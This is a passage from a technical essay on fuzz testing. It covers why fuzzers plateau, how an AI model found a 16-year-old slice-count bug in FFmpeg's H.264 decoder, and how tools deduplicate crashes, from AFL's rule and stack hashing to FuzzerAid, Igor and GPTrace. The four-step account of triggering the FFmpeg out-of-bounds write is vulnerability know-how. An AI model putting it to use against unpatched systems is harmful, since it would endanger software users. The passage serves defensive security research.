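A tester who has no suitable file can supply a dictionary, a list of byte sequences and keywords that the fuzzer inserts whole. A dictionary for a database might contain keywords from its query language, such as SELECT. The fuzzer then doesn't have to generate these keywords by chance, although it still has to insert them somewhere useful.

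Somebody has to know the right words to write a dictionary. REDQUEEN, a fuzzer that solves many comparisons without symbolic execution, gets these words from the running program. If an input contains the bytes "ABCD" and the program compares them with "IHDR", the name of a section in PNG files, REDQUEEN records both sides of the comparison, finds "ABCD" in the input and replaces it with "IHDR". AFL++ includes a version of this technique called CmpLog. The technique works when the program compares bytes that it has copied from the input with little or no change. Checksums are harder because the program calculates them from many bytes, and the calculated value usually doesn't appear in the file.

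Symbolic execution can handle conditions that involve arithmetic on several parts of the input. When it finds an input that gets past a branch where the search had stalled, testers give that input to the fuzzer as a seed, so the fuzzer can explore the code behind the branch at full speed. Checksums and encryption can defeat symbolic execution too, because the solver may be unable to work backwards from the result to an input.

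None of these methods helps with code that the test never calls. To fuzz a library, a developer writes a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's input to some of the library's functions. If the harness only opens images, no input will test the code that saves them. A new harness can therefore help more than running the old one for weeks longer. Writing one used to require someone who knew the library well, but language models can now do much of the work. Someone still has to check the result, because a harness that calls functions in an order the library forbids will cause crashes that don't come from bugs in the library.

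Restarting the fuzzer can also help. Its inputs all descend from the seeds in its queue, so a few early discoveries can concentrate the search on one part of the program. A fresh run may explore another part. Repeated runs find different bugs, and in one experiment no single run found all nine of a program's bugs. The new run has to rediscover what the old one found, but those discoveries are the easy ones, and the tester can combine the two sets of seeds afterwards.

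A bigger change is to switch to a different fuzzer. Microsoft's post argues that the chance of finding a bug depends more on the fuzzer than on the program. Even after a sophisticated fuzzer has run many millions of inputs, someone may find many new bugs with five lines of Python. On this view, twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. The post offers no measurements, but the Cyber Grand Challenge comparison is consistent with this view. AFL and AFLFast each found errors that the other missed, even though AFLFast is only a modified version of AFL.

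It is hard to tell which remedy helps most for the effort, partly because testers tend to use several at once. Google (2014) fuzzed FFmpeg, a widely used audio and video library, for more than two years. The company began with simple alterations, easily available sample files and about 500 processor cores. By the end it had better alterations, a corpus that covered more code and 2,000 cores, so the overall results don't show how much each change contributed.

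### When the code runs but does not fail

Twelve years later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a bug that none of these remedies is designed to find. Anthropic's language model found it in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format. Part of the bug dates from 2003. A rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, which fuzzers and human reviewers missed for the next 16 years.

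H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and groups the blocks into slices. To smooth the edges between blocks, the decoder sometimes needs the pixels of a neighbouring block, but only if that block belongs to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table with the slice number of every block. The bug arises in four steps:

1. Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535. The variable that counts slices has 32 bits and no upper limit.
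2. Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535, which stands for "no slice owns this position".
3. An attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices. Counting from zero, the last one has the number 65,535.
4. When the decoder processes a block in that slice at the edge of the picture, it looks up a neighbour that doesn't exist. The table contains 65,535, which matches the current slice, so the decoder treats the neighbour as real and writes outside its memory.

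The program then crashes. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the bug critical, because an attacker can write only a few bytes and would struggle to do anything useful with them.

Normal videos have only a few slices per frame. They constantly run the code that compares slice numbers, so a coverage report would show that code as fully tested, but it fails only when a slice number reaches an extreme value. If every slice covered different blocks, reaching that value would take a frame of at least 65,536 blocks, or 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. AFL prefers small files that run quickly, so it is less likely to build such a frame.

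Anthropic claimed that automated tools had hit the faulty line behind this bug five million times. The claim appears in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the programme that gave selected organisations access to the model. Anthropic does not explain which tools these were, which line it means or how it counted, and the technical account that Carlini and colleagues published the same day doesn't include the number. The number may also be less impressive than it sounds. A high-definition frame has about 8,000 blocks, so if the line runs once per block, 25 seconds of ordinary video would run it five million times.

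The way AFL counts how often code runs may help explain why fuzzers made no progress towards the bug, though this is an inference from AFL's design and not something Anthropic reports. AFL puts all counts of 128 or more into one bucket, so if a piece of code runs once per slice, frames with 130 and 250 slices leave the same record. Because its one-byte counter wraps around, AFL would record 60,000 slices as 96. A frame with nearly enough slices to cause the crash therefore doesn't register as new, and AFL has no basis for keeping it. In the "bad!" program, each correct letter opened a new branch, but here nothing equivalent marks progress between a handful of slices and 65,536.

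The bug also shows a limit of the Good–Turing estimate. A random alteration has practically no chance of producing 65,536 slices, so a fuzzer's estimate of the risk per input could be tiny and correct even though someone could trigger the bug by deliberately building the right file.

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the vulnerability, chose its inputs differently from a fuzzer. In a typical run, it read the source code, guessed what might go wrong, and ran the program to check. AddressSanitizer then confirmed the crash, as it would for a fuzzer. Anthropic ran the model on FFmpeg several hundred times, starting each run from a different file, at a total cost of about $10,000. The runs also found several other vulnerabilities.

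A 27-year-old bug that the model found in the operating system OpenBSD also depends on an unusual value. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps in the data that another computer has confirmed receiving. It crashes when one message makes it delete the only gap in the list and then try to add another after it. Each step is routine by itself, but one message can cause both only if a number in it is below one limit and above a higher one, which should be impossible. A number about two billion away from the expected range makes the comparison overflow, so the program accepts both conditions as true.

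A fuzzer can look for failures like these if the tester gives it more than coverage to guide the search. For example, it could keep any file with more slices than all previous files, which would let it approach 65,536 in small steps. A program that generates valid videos could also deliberately choose extreme values. Both methods require somebody to suspect that the number of slices matters.

It isn't always clear which sort of plateau hid a bug. InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026) reports PixelSmash, another 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which the company JFrog disclosed. Years of automated testing had missed it too, but without a coverage record for the faulty code, nobody can tell whether fuzzers had never reached that code or had run it without triggering the failure.

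### Programs that remember earlier inputs

A stateful program's response to an input depends on what it received before. For example, a mail server may accept a command only after the sender has introduced itself. Coverage can't distinguish two sessions that run the same code but leave the server in different states, even though a bug may appear in only one of those states. Conversely, two sessions can run different code but leave the server in states that behave identically. The fuzzer then keeps both as seeds and explores the same behaviour twice.

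Hazimeh built a tool, Tango, to measure this second problem. When an input produces something new from one of a fuzzer's saved states, Tango tries that input on the other saved states. If two states respond in the same way, it groups them. He applied it to eight programs, including mail and encryption software, using seeds from Tango itself and from AFLNet and Nyx-Net, two fuzzers for stateful programs. In most of the larger seed sets, the states were spread very unevenly among the groups. If a fuzzer chooses at random from 100 saved states, and 90 of them behave alike, it will spend about 90% of its turns on the same behaviour.

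Hazimeh concludes that fuzzers guided only by code coverage could spend more than 80% of their time repeating their own work on such programs. This figure is probably best read as a rough upper estimate, because real fuzzers don't choose seeds purely at random. Two states that have responded alike in every test so far may also differ on some later input, in which case the time spent on both was not wasted.

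Grouping the states takes time too. Testing 1,000 states against one another requires almost a million extra runs, and most of this work comes at the start, when the fuzzer is finding new states fastest. Hazimeh avoided some of the tests by predicting their results from earlier groups. With new states in batches of 50, this skipped more than 80% of the tests and still gave the right answer about 90% of the time. The predictions worked worst on dnsmasq, a server that looks up internet addresses. Each lookup is independent of the ones before, so the states had no real differences. When Tango wrongly separated two states, later predictions could repeat the mistake.

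## Grouping crashes by stack trace or by code covered

A fuzzer can produce thousands of crashing inputs without identifying the bugs that caused the crashes. The two most common ways of grouping these inputs compare either the edges that each run took or the stack trace at the moment of the crash. Both are fast because these records are easy to collect.

AFL counts a crash as unique if the run took an edge that no earlier crashing run had taken, or missed an edge that all earlier crashing runs had taken. It saves only the unique crashes.

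Other tools compare stack traces. From the top, a stack trace lists the function that crashed, the function that called it, and so on down to `main`, where the program began. Each entry is called a frame. The tool converts the top few frames, usually three to five, into a short code called a stack hash, and groups crashes that have the same hash.

AFL's whitepaper, now part of AFL++'s *Technical Details*, explains why AFL doesn't group crashes by stack trace. A tool that groups crashes only by address will put unrelated bugs together if they crash in a common library function, such as the one that copies text. A tool that hashes the whole trace can split one bug into a huge number of groups. For example, if a function calls itself once for every nested bracket in a file, each depth of nesting produces a different trace.

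### Four crashes in a small program

Both methods can make both kinds of error. The following example extends one from *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, by George Klees and colleagues. A program passes a piece of text through several functions to `output`, which crashes if it receives a wrong address for the text. Three other functions, `format`, `trim` and `f`, each have a bug that can make the address wrong.

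| Crash | Functions active at the crash | Function with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `main` → `f` → `format` → `prepare` → `output` | `format` |
| 2 | `main` → `g` → `format` → `prepare` → `output` | `format` |
| 3 | `main` → `f` → `trim` → `prepare` → `output` | `trim` |
| 4 | `main` → `f` → `format` → `prepare` → `output` | `f` |

A perfect method would put crashes 1 and 2 together and give crashes 3 and 4 a group each.

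Under AFL's rule, each arrow counts as an edge. AFL saves crash 1 because it is the first. It saves crash 2 because the edge from `main` to `g` is new, but the bug is the same, so this is a splitting error. It rightly saves crash 3, which has a new edge from `f` to `trim`. Crash 4 has no new edge, and it contains the only edge that the first three crashes share, from `prepare` to `output`. AFL therefore discards it and loses the bug in `f`, which is a merging error. AFL reports three unique crashes, which happens to be the right number of bugs, but two of them come from `format`. If crash 4 had come first, AFL would have discarded crash 1 and saved one crash from each bug.

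The result of stack hashing depends on the number of frames:

| Frames compared | Groups | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | Merges all three bugs |
| 3 | {1, 2, 4}, {3} | Merges the bugs in `format` and `f` |
| 4 or 5 | {1, 4}, {2}, {3} | Splits the bug in `format`, and still merges it with the one in `f` |

No number of stack frames groups all four crashes correctly. Three frames are enough to tell `format` from `trim` only because both are third from the top of the stack. If there were another function call between `prepare` and `output`, the tool would need four frames.

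Edge coverage includes code that finished running before the crash, while the stack trace leaves it out. Insinuator's *How Fuzzers Decide if a Crash is Unique*, a post on a security blog, shows the effect with two small C programs. Both check whether the input starts with a digit, with a separate branch for each digit. In one program, every branch leads to the same crash at the end of `main`, where the program frees a piece of memory a second time. AFL++ recorded 5,571 crashes there and counted ten as unique. Honggfuzz, a fuzzer that uses stack hashes, recorded 2,454 and counted one.

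In the other program, each branch calls the same faulty function, which crashes immediately, and both fuzzers counted ten unique crashes. A tool that compared only function names would have counted one, because every trace contains the same two names. Honggfuzz also hashes the address that each call came from, and `main` makes the call from a different line for each digit.

AFL's developers knew that their rule would split bugs. AFL++'s *Interpreting output* tells users to expect an inflated crash count early in a run, but says the inflation "should quickly taper off". After the first crash, each edge can make only one later crash unique, either by appearing or by being absent for the first time. A program with 5,000 edges can therefore produce at most 5,001 unique crashes in a run, which is still a lot to read if they all come from one bug.

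### Testing both methods against real fixes

Klees and colleagues used cxxfilt, a utility that turns the coded names in compiled C++ programs back into readable ones, to measure the errors. They fuzzed an old version with AFL and AFLFast in 24-hour runs and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule had counted as unique. Developers had since fixed most of the bugs, so the researchers could use the fixes to group the crashes. They built 812 versions of the program, one for each change to its source files, and ran every input on every version. When a change stopped an input from crashing the program, they assigned the input to the bug fixed by that change.

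A change elsewhere in a program can move data around in memory so that an old bug still corrupts some of it but no longer causes a crash. To avoid mistaking this for a fix, they compiled every version with sanitizers and counted any sanitizer report as a crash. They also read each change that had stopped a crash, in case it fixed several bugs at once. They divided one such change, a batch of updates imported from another copy of the code, into five fixes.

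This left nine bugs. Another 98 inputs still crashed the newest version. Excluding those inputs, AFL had counted 57,044 unique crashes, or more than 6,300 per bug. Stack hashing with three frames produced 595 groups, or about 66 per bug.

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes that also matched other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
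| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The total of 595 includes four hashes, not in this table, from inputs that stopped crashing after changes that didn't seem to fix anything.

Stack hashing worked perfectly for bug H, whose 568 inputs all had one hash that no other crash shared, but it split bug B's crashes into 362 groups. It also grouped crashes from different bugs together. Counting a hash once for each bug it matched, about 16% of the hashes matched crashes from more than one bug, including every hash for bug G.

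The comparison makes AFL's rule look worse than it is. AFL applied the rule separately in each run, so the 57,044 crashes include many that would be duplicates across runs, whereas the 595 hashes are a total for all runs combined. For a single bug in a single run, the paper gives rough figures of 500 unique crashes under AFL's rule and 46 stack hashes. Stack hashing still did much better, but by a factor of about 11 rather than 96.

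In another way, the experiment makes AFL's rule look better than it is. It shows how badly the rule splits bugs but not how often the rule merges them, because the researchers could test only the crashes that AFL had saved. If AFL had thrown away the only crash from a tenth bug, as it threw away crash 4 in the small program, the experiment would have missed that bug.

The results also come from one program, and the researchers leave open whether others would behave the same way. They may have misjudged a few fixes, but no plausible number of mistakes would raise the bug count from nine to hundreds.

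### Why merging is worse when the aim is variety

After a merging error, the tester may never see one of the bugs, because people usually examine one crash per group and assume the rest are the same. Van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues (2018), in *Semantic Crash Bucketing*, call such missed bugs suppressed. Their example is a function with two separate null-pointer faults, which a simple stack-based rule would report as one.

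When a group contains crashes from more than one bug, testers usually miss the rarer bug. If a group has 10,000 crashes from a common bug and two from a rare one, a tester who examines one crash at random has a 1 in 5,001 chance of seeing the rare bug. In cxxfilt, both of bug G's inputs were grouped with crashes from other bugs, so a tester could easily have missed it. Bug B had 343 hashes that it shared with no other bug, so a tester could hardly have missed it.

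This suggests that a tester who wants varied failures should compare more frames and accept more splitting. But splitting can also hide rare bugs, when it creates more groups than anyone can read. The three most common of the nine bugs in cxxfilt accounted for 98% of the crashing inputs and 91% of the stack hashes. A tester would therefore have seen one of the six rarer bugs 2% of the time by picking inputs at random, and 9% of the time by picking hashes. Stack hashing helped, but with perfect grouping, meaning one group per bug, two picks in three would have shown a rarer bug.

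The same imbalance makes crash counts a poor measure of a fuzzer. Every run found bugs B, D and E, but none found more than five of the other six. If one run produces 100 crashes and another produces 101, the extra crash could be worthless or the only sign of a new bug.

AFLFast found far more unique crashes in cxxfilt than AFL did, a difference that would almost never arise by chance between two equally good fuzzers (p = 10^−10). But it found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.066). The lead in crashes greatly exaggerated the lead in bugs, although a result this close to significance doesn't show that the two fuzzers are equally good at finding bugs. The exaggeration may be partly due to AFLFast's preference for rarely taken paths, because AFL's rule can count an old bug reached by a new path as another unique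 crash.

### Duplicates in the Linux kernel

Google's syzbot service groups kernel crashes by the function that crashed and the type of error. A typical group has the title "KASAN: use-after-free Read in map_lookup_elem", where KASAN is the kernel's version of AddressSanitizer. This method is close to a stack hash with one frame.

*An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) checked syzbot's groups against the patches that developers later wrote. It covered every fixed bug from September 2017 to November 2020. Syzbot had reduced 3.24 million crashes to 2,526 bug reports, one for each crash title, but the patches showed only 1,686 bugs. Of the reports, 1,191 (47.1%) shared a bug with at least one other report. If one report per bug is enough, 840 reports (a third) were unnecessary.

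Syzbot therefore produced about 1.5 reports per bug, far fewer than the 66 hashes per bug in cxxfilt. Four in five syzbot bugs had only one report. Most of the others had two, but one had 45. Part of the difference from cxxfilt is probably that grouping by one stack frame splits each bug into fewer groups than grouping by three. Grouping by one frame should also merge more distinct bugs, but Mu and colleagues did not count merging errors.

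They left these errors out because syzbot has a way to recover from them. One report, about a memory leak in a function named `hub_event`, covered several leaks in different device drivers. After developers fixed one of them, syzbot, which tests each new version of the kernel, kept reporting crashes under the same title, so the developers could tell that something was still wrong. A merged bug can therefore still be found later, provided that somebody fixes the first bug and the fuzzer runs again. A tester who has only a folder of crashes can't recover merged bugs this way.

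To find out why syzbot splits bugs, five kernel specialists spent about 2,400 hours on a sample of 120 bugs with several reports, and managed to reproduce 109. Some bugs had more than one cause:

| Cause of the different reports | Bugs affected |
|---|---|
| Different inputs | 55 |
| Timing of threads | 18 |
| State of memory | 18 |
| Different kernel versions | 14 |
| Different sanitizers | 13 |
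| Functions that the compiler had merged into their callers | 8 |

In half of the bugs, different inputs reached the fault by different routes or in different circumstances, as crashes 1 and 2 do in the small program. Several of the other causes can produce different reports even when the input is the same. In one bug, a thread releases an object while another thread is about to use it. Depending on which thread gets there first, the kernel either warns that nothing should still be using the object or reports a read of freed memory in a different function. In another bug, the kernel reads from an address far outside the right area. KASAN reports an out-of-bounds access if the address falls in a guard zone around another object, and a use-after-free if it falls in freed memory. Comparing more or fewer frames would not group these reports together, because the top frame or the type of error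 already differs.

Splitting also caused developers problems beyond the extra reading. In 16.6% of the bugs with several reports, entirely separate groups of maintainers handled the different reports. After developers closed the first report of a bug, the others usually stayed open for up to 50 days, and in 5% of cases for more than 200. Mu and colleagues also found incomplete patches, written by developers who had seen only some of the bug's effects. Splitting can therefore leave part of a bug unfixed, though that is still easier to correct than a bug nobody has seen.

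### Whether practice has improved

AFL++ renamed these crashes from "unique" to "saved" in version 4.00c, released on 26 January 2022, "to be more precise" (AFL++, *Changelog*, 2022). The changelog entry records no change to the rule, but the new name makes it harder to mistake the number for a count of bugs.

Researchers have been slower to change. Klees and colleagues surveyed 32 fuzzing papers from 2012 to 2018 and found that only about a quarter counted bugs directly. Seven grouped crashes by AFL's rule and seven by stack hashes. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that 71% compared fuzzers by the new or known bugs each one found. The difference between these figures may overstate the improvement, since the two surveys might have classified papers differently and a paper can report bugs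 without having grouped its crashes carefully.

For their review, Schloegel and colleagues also repeated parts of the experiments in eight papers. One of these papers introduced MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that use too much memory, and claimed that it was better than AFL partly because it found more unique crashes. They traced the crashes in three programs to their causes, using a developer's patch and their own analysis. MemLock produced significantly more unique crashes, but it found three bugs and AFL found four. Schloegel and colleagues suggest that MemLock inflates the count because it favours inputs that cause deeper chains of function calls, which can produce many different records for one bug.

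Statistical testing is still poor. Of the 150 papers, 63% used no statistical test, and another 15% used the common Mann–Whitney test on five runs or fewer. This test uses only the order of the results. If two fuzzers are equally good and each is run three times, the six results can fall in 20 equally likely orders. In two of these, every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other, so even the clearest possible win would happen by chance one time in ten. Three runs of each fuzzer can therefore never give a significant result at the 5% level.

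Counting official vulnerability numbers, or CVEs, doesn't solve the problem either. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs that 35 papers had claimed, and found that developers had fixed or acknowledged only 43% of the faults. Six of MemLock's CVEs referred to the same bug in a small JavaScript engine. Researchers who get credit for each CVE have a reason to report one bug as several.

A benchmark with known bugs avoids the need to group crashes. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, took 118 real bugs that developers had fixed in seven widely used programs and put them back into recent versions. Before each faulty line, they added a check that records which bug the run has come to. For a line that divides by `a * b`, the check is:

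`magma_log(42, (a == 0) | (b == 0))`

The number 42 identifies the bug. When the program reaches this check, Magma records that the fuzzer has reached bug 42. If `a` or `b` is zero, Magma also records that the fuzzer has triggered the bug, regardless of the stack trace and even if the program doesn't crash. The check doesn't use a branch, because a coverage-guided fuzzer would count taking it as new coverage, which would guide the fuzzer toward the bug. After a run triggers its first bug, Magma ignores the other checks, since the program may have corrupted the data they use.

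Few researchers have adopted Magma. Schloegel and colleagues found that six of the 150 papers used it and 91 used no benchmark. The share without a benchmark has not fallen, and 24 of the 31 papers from 2023 used none. Researchers have largely stopped using LAVA-M, an older benchmark whose artificial bugs are too easy to find, and most seem not to have replaced it. LAVA-M appeared in 10 of 22 papers in 2019 and only two of 31 in 2023.

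Magma's bugs had already been found, so they may be easier to find than those still hidden in the same programs. When a crash in one of these programs matches none of the 118 bugs, a person has to work out the cause. A person also has to work out the cause of every crash in programs that nobody has prepared this way, which include nearly all the software that people fuzz to find new bugs.

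## Grouping crashes by their cause

The best evidence that two crashes share a bug is a fix that stops both, but a fix usually comes only after somebody has sorted the crashes and found the cause. Bai and colleagues say that finding the cause is the hardest part of sorting kernel crashes, and it still depends on experts. Four slower methods are meant to automate some of this work. Semantic Crash Bucketing and FuzzerAid change the program and rerun the crashing inputs. Igor simplifies each crash before comparing it with the others, and GPTrace uses a language model to compare ordinary crash reports.

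### Stopping the crash with a rough fix

Semantic Crash Bucketing, which van Tonder and colleagues built, makes fixes that stop a crash without making the program work properly. One of their examples comes from the database SQLite. A function returned an error code when a query had an invalid FROM clause, but the code that called it ignored the error. SQLite carried on and crashed later, in a different file, when it tried to read through a null pointer named `zSpan`. The developers' fix checks the error code and abandons the query. Semantic Crash Bucketing put this check just before the crashing line:

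```
if (zSpan == NULL) {
    exit(101);
}
```

To write such a check, the tool runs the crashing input in a debugger and looks for a null pointer on the line where the program crashed. If it finds none, it steps back through the preceding code. It then inserts the pointer's name into a template, recompiles the program and confirms that the input no longer crashes it. Finally, it runs the other crashing inputs on the changed program and groups those that no longer crash it.

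Buffer overflows need a different template, because the program often crashes some time after the overflow. The tool lists the library calls that the program made and works backwards through those that copy data. It limits each copy, for example to one byte, and checks whether the crash disappears. Exiting before the copy would also stop the crash, but it would hide any bug later in the program. In the extreme case, exiting at the very start would stop every crash and merge all the bugs into one group.

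Van Tonder and colleagues tested the method on 21 known bugs in six programs. Making and checking a fix took 18 seconds on average, including recompilation. For 19 of the bugs, the rough fix grouped the crashes exactly as a proper fix did. The rough fixes for the other two, both in SQLite, missed seven crashes in total, because the same fault had made the program crash somewhere else. AFL had reported 754 duplicates of the 21 bugs, and grouping with the rough fixes left one duplicate.

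The experiment is a good test of splitting but a narrower test of merging. SQLite had 12 of the bugs and the web browser w3m had four, all involving null pointers, and no rough fix in either program stopped crashes from another bug. Each of the three overflows was the only bug tested in its program, so its fix could not have merged it with another. Somebody has to write new templates for other kinds of bug. The method can also split a bug if the same null pointer causes crashes in two places, since each place would get its own check.

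*PatchIsland* (2026), a system that repairs bugs while a fuzzer is still running, uses language models instead of templates to write patches. It tries existing patches on each new crash and marks the crash as a duplicate if any of them stops it. This assumes that the patch is correct. A patch that disables too much of the program would cause crashes from different bugs to be marked as duplicates, just as an early exit would.

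### Cutting the program down to the bug

Joshy and Le (2022), in *FuzzerAid*, remove everything from the program that a crash doesn't need. What remains is a small program that they call a fault signature. The tool works as follows:

1. It runs one crashing input and records which statements the program executes.
2. It copies the functions containing those statements, along with the definitions they need, into a new program.
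3. It deletes statements from this program for as long as the input still causes the same failure at the same place.
4. It runs the other crashing inputs on the result. Those that fail in the same way, at the same line and with the same stack trace, join the group.
5. It makes a new signature from a crash that doesn't fit any existing one, and continues until it has tried them all.
6. It merges signatures that are very similar.

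For one bug in w3m, this reduced 80,000 lines of code to fewer than 100. In a simpler example, a program calls the same faulty function whether or not its input starts with "a". AFL's rule would count an input that starts with "a" and one that doesn't as two unique crashes. The signature contains only the call to the faulty function, so both inputs crash it and go in one group.

The last step is necessary because a bug that the program can reach by different routes may produce several signatures. FuzzerAid scores each pair by averaging two numbers:

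`code similarity = (lines in longer signature − edits needed) / lines in longer signature`

`stack similarity = functions in both traces / functions in longer trace`

Suppose two signatures have 100 lines each, and it takes 30 edits to turn one into the other. Their stack traces have four functions each and share three. The code similarity is 0.70 and the stack similarity is 0.75, so the average is 0.725. FuzzerAid merges signatures that score at least 0.7, so it would merge these.

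Joshy and Le tested FuzzerAid on 3,020 crashes from 15 bugs in four C programs. It made 55 signatures and merged them into 17 groups, none of which mixed crashes from different bugs. It failed to group 25 crashes because it couldn't build a signature for them. AFL's rule produced 1,276 groups from the same crashes, and stack hashing with five frames produced 159.

Two SQLite bugs each had one group too many, because their signatures fell just short of the 0.7 threshold. A slightly lower threshold would have joined each bug's groups, but in another program it might also join signatures from different bugs. The tool could, in principle, also merge different bugs because it checks only that the original input still crashes the reduced program. If it deletes a condition the bug normally depends on, inputs that never triggered this bug could crash the signature as well.

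FuzzerAid also takes time. A run on a signature may hang, so the tool stops it after a minute. If an input doesn't reproduce the failure, the tool tries it ten times in total, in case the program behaves differently from run to run. An input that hung every time would take ten minutes for one signature.

### Simplifying the run before comparing it

Coverage-guided fuzzers try to reach as much code as possible, so their crashing inputs often run a lot of code unrelated to the bug. *Igor* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reverses this goal by altering each crashing input to find one that crashes at the same location but runs less code.

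Shortening the input file does not remove enough edges. On crashes from one bug in OpenSSL, an encryption library, AFL's tool for shortening files made them 41% smaller on average but reduced the number of edges by only 5%. Igor uses this tool first, then spends 15 minutes fuzzing each crash. It keeps an altered input if the program still crashes and no longer takes at least one of the earlier edges, even if it takes new ones. Allowing new edges lets the search get out of dead ends. Igor also keeps a crashing input if the program takes some edges fewer times and none more often.

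Igor then represents each simplified run as a control-flow graph, in which the points are blocks of code and the lines are jumps between them. A loop looks the same in this graph whether it runs ten times or a thousand. Igor measures how similar each pair of graphs is and sorts the crashes into two groups, then three, and so on up to 16. It keeps the number of groups with the highest silhouette score, which is high when crashes are much closer to their own group than to any other.

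The simplification makes a large difference on some programs. In tiffcp, a tool that copies images, five bugs caused 991 crashes. Igor sorted these into 17 groups without the 15 minutes of fuzzing and six groups with it. Across ten programs with 39 bugs, it made 48 groups.

Jiang and colleagues estimate that spending 15 minutes on each of their 5,531 sampled crashes would take about 1,383 hours of processor time. That is less than 0.3% of the time it took to find the crashes, but far more than stack hashing takes.

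The silhouette score is defined only for two or more groups, so Igor alone can't show that all the crashes come from one bug. Jiang and colleagues recommend comparing its result with that of stack hashing and using whichever gives fewer groups.

Igor can also miss rare bugs. When one of the tiffcp bugs had only three crashes, Igor grouped them with another bug's crashes. Jiang and colleagues used AFL's crash mode to make 50 similar crashes from the three, and Igor then separated the bug correctly. Igor now generates extra crashes this way for any crash location with fewer than ten. This won't help a rare bug that crashes at the same location as a common one, because that location will already have plenty of crashes.

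In a few cases, Igor's groups were better than the official records. One vulnerability number in tiffcp covered two different bugs. In the font library FreeType, three vulnerability numbers with separate patches referred to one bug that the developers had fixed in parts. Patches are the usual standard for judging these tools, but counting by patch would have treated this bug as three.

### Comparing crash reports with a language model

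*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) goes back to stack traces but doesn't require them to match exactly. When AddressSanitizer stops a program, it prints a report that gives the type and location of the memory error, and GPTrace uses this report too.

GPTrace prepares three texts for each crash: the stack trace, the same trace without the values passed to each function, and the sanitizer report without its own copy of the trace. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Texts that the model represents as similar get positions close together. GPTrace scales the three embeddings to the same length, so that none dominates, and adds them:

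`v = a/|a| + b/|b| + c/|c|`

Here a, b and c are the embeddings of the three texts, and |a| is the length of a. The tool then looks for dense clusters of crashes. It doesn't need the number of bugs beforehand, and it can leave an unusual crash in a group by itself.

The result depends on how close two crashes must be to share a group, so GPTrace tries many maximum distances. It scores each resulting grouping by how dense and well separated its groups are, and selects up to ten that score within 20% of the best. It then keeps the groupings that stay the same over a wide range of distances and picks the one with the fewest groups.

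Like stack hashing, GPTrace infers from the symptoms of two crashes whether they have the same cause, whereas Semantic Crash Bucketing and FuzzerAid test this. If two bugs produce nearly identical traces and reports, GPTrace has little information to tell them apart. Its advantage over stack hashing is that one extra function in a trace doesn't automatically create a new group.

GPTrace is also fast. Herter and colleagues used it to process more than 300,000 crashes in under ten hours with OpenAI's online service, and in about 40 minutes with a smaller model on their own machine.

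### Scoring a grouping

To compare these tools, researchers need to measure both splitting and merging. Purity measures merging as the fraction of all crashes that come from the most common bug in their group. Inverse purity measures splitting as the fraction of all crashes that are in the group with the most crashes from their bug.

Take ten made-up crashes, six from bug A, three from bug B and one from bug C. A tool sorts them into three groups:

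- four crashes from A
- two crashes from A
- three crashes from B and one from C

The most common bugs in the three groups account for 4, 2 and 3 crashes, so purity is 9/10, or 90%. The largest number of crashes from each bug in any one group is 4 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, so inverse purity is 8/10, or 80%.

The F-measure combines the two kinds of error. For a given bug and group, precision is the share of the group that comes from the bug, and recall is the share of the bug's crashes that are in the group. The score for the pair is:

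`F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

Each bug gets the score of its best group, and the overall F-measure is the average of these scores, weighted by how many crashes each bug has. Bug A's best group has a precision of 1 and a recall of 4/6, so A scores 0.80. B has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1, which gives 0.86. C has a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1, which gives 0.40. The weighted average is (6 × 0.80 + 3 × 0.86 + 1 × 0.40) / 10, or about 78%.

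| How the tool groups the ten crashes | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three groups above | 90% | 80% | 78% |
| One group per crash | 100% | 30% | 42% |
| One group for everything | 60% | 100% | 61% |
| A and C together, B alone | 90% | 100% | 88% |
| A split into two groups of three, B alone, C alone | 100% | 70% | 80% |

A grouping method can get perfect purity by giving each crash its own group, so that nothing is merged, or perfect inverse purity by putting all crashes in one group, so that nothing is split. Neither grouping saves the tester any work or shows how many bugs there are.

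The last two rows matter most to a tester who wants varied failures. Putting C in A's group hides C almost completely, but this grouping gets a higher F-measure than one that keeps all three bugs apart and splits A's crashes across groups. C accounts for only one crash in ten, so losing it hardly affects the score.

In *A comparison of extrinsic clustering evaluation metrics based on formal constraints*, Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues (2009) set out several conditions that a good clustering score should meet, and found that only BCubed, of the scores they examined, met them all. BCubed works out precision and recall for each crash separately and averages them. But it also gives every crash equal weight, and in this example it too gives a higher score to the grouping that hides C, 91% against 82%.

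### GPTrace against three other methods

Herter and colleagues compared GPTrace with Igor, stack hashing and a method called DeFault. They used the crashes that Jiang and colleagues had collected and labelled, and could reproduce more than 300,000 of them, from 50 known bugs in 14 programs.

DeFault, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), compares runs that crash with runs that don't. It finds the blocks of code whose execution best indicates a crash, and groups crashes by which of these blocks ran. The original code isn't public, so Herter and colleagues wrote their own version from the paper's description. Their version may give worse results than the original.

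The last column of this table leaves out the four programs that have only one bug:
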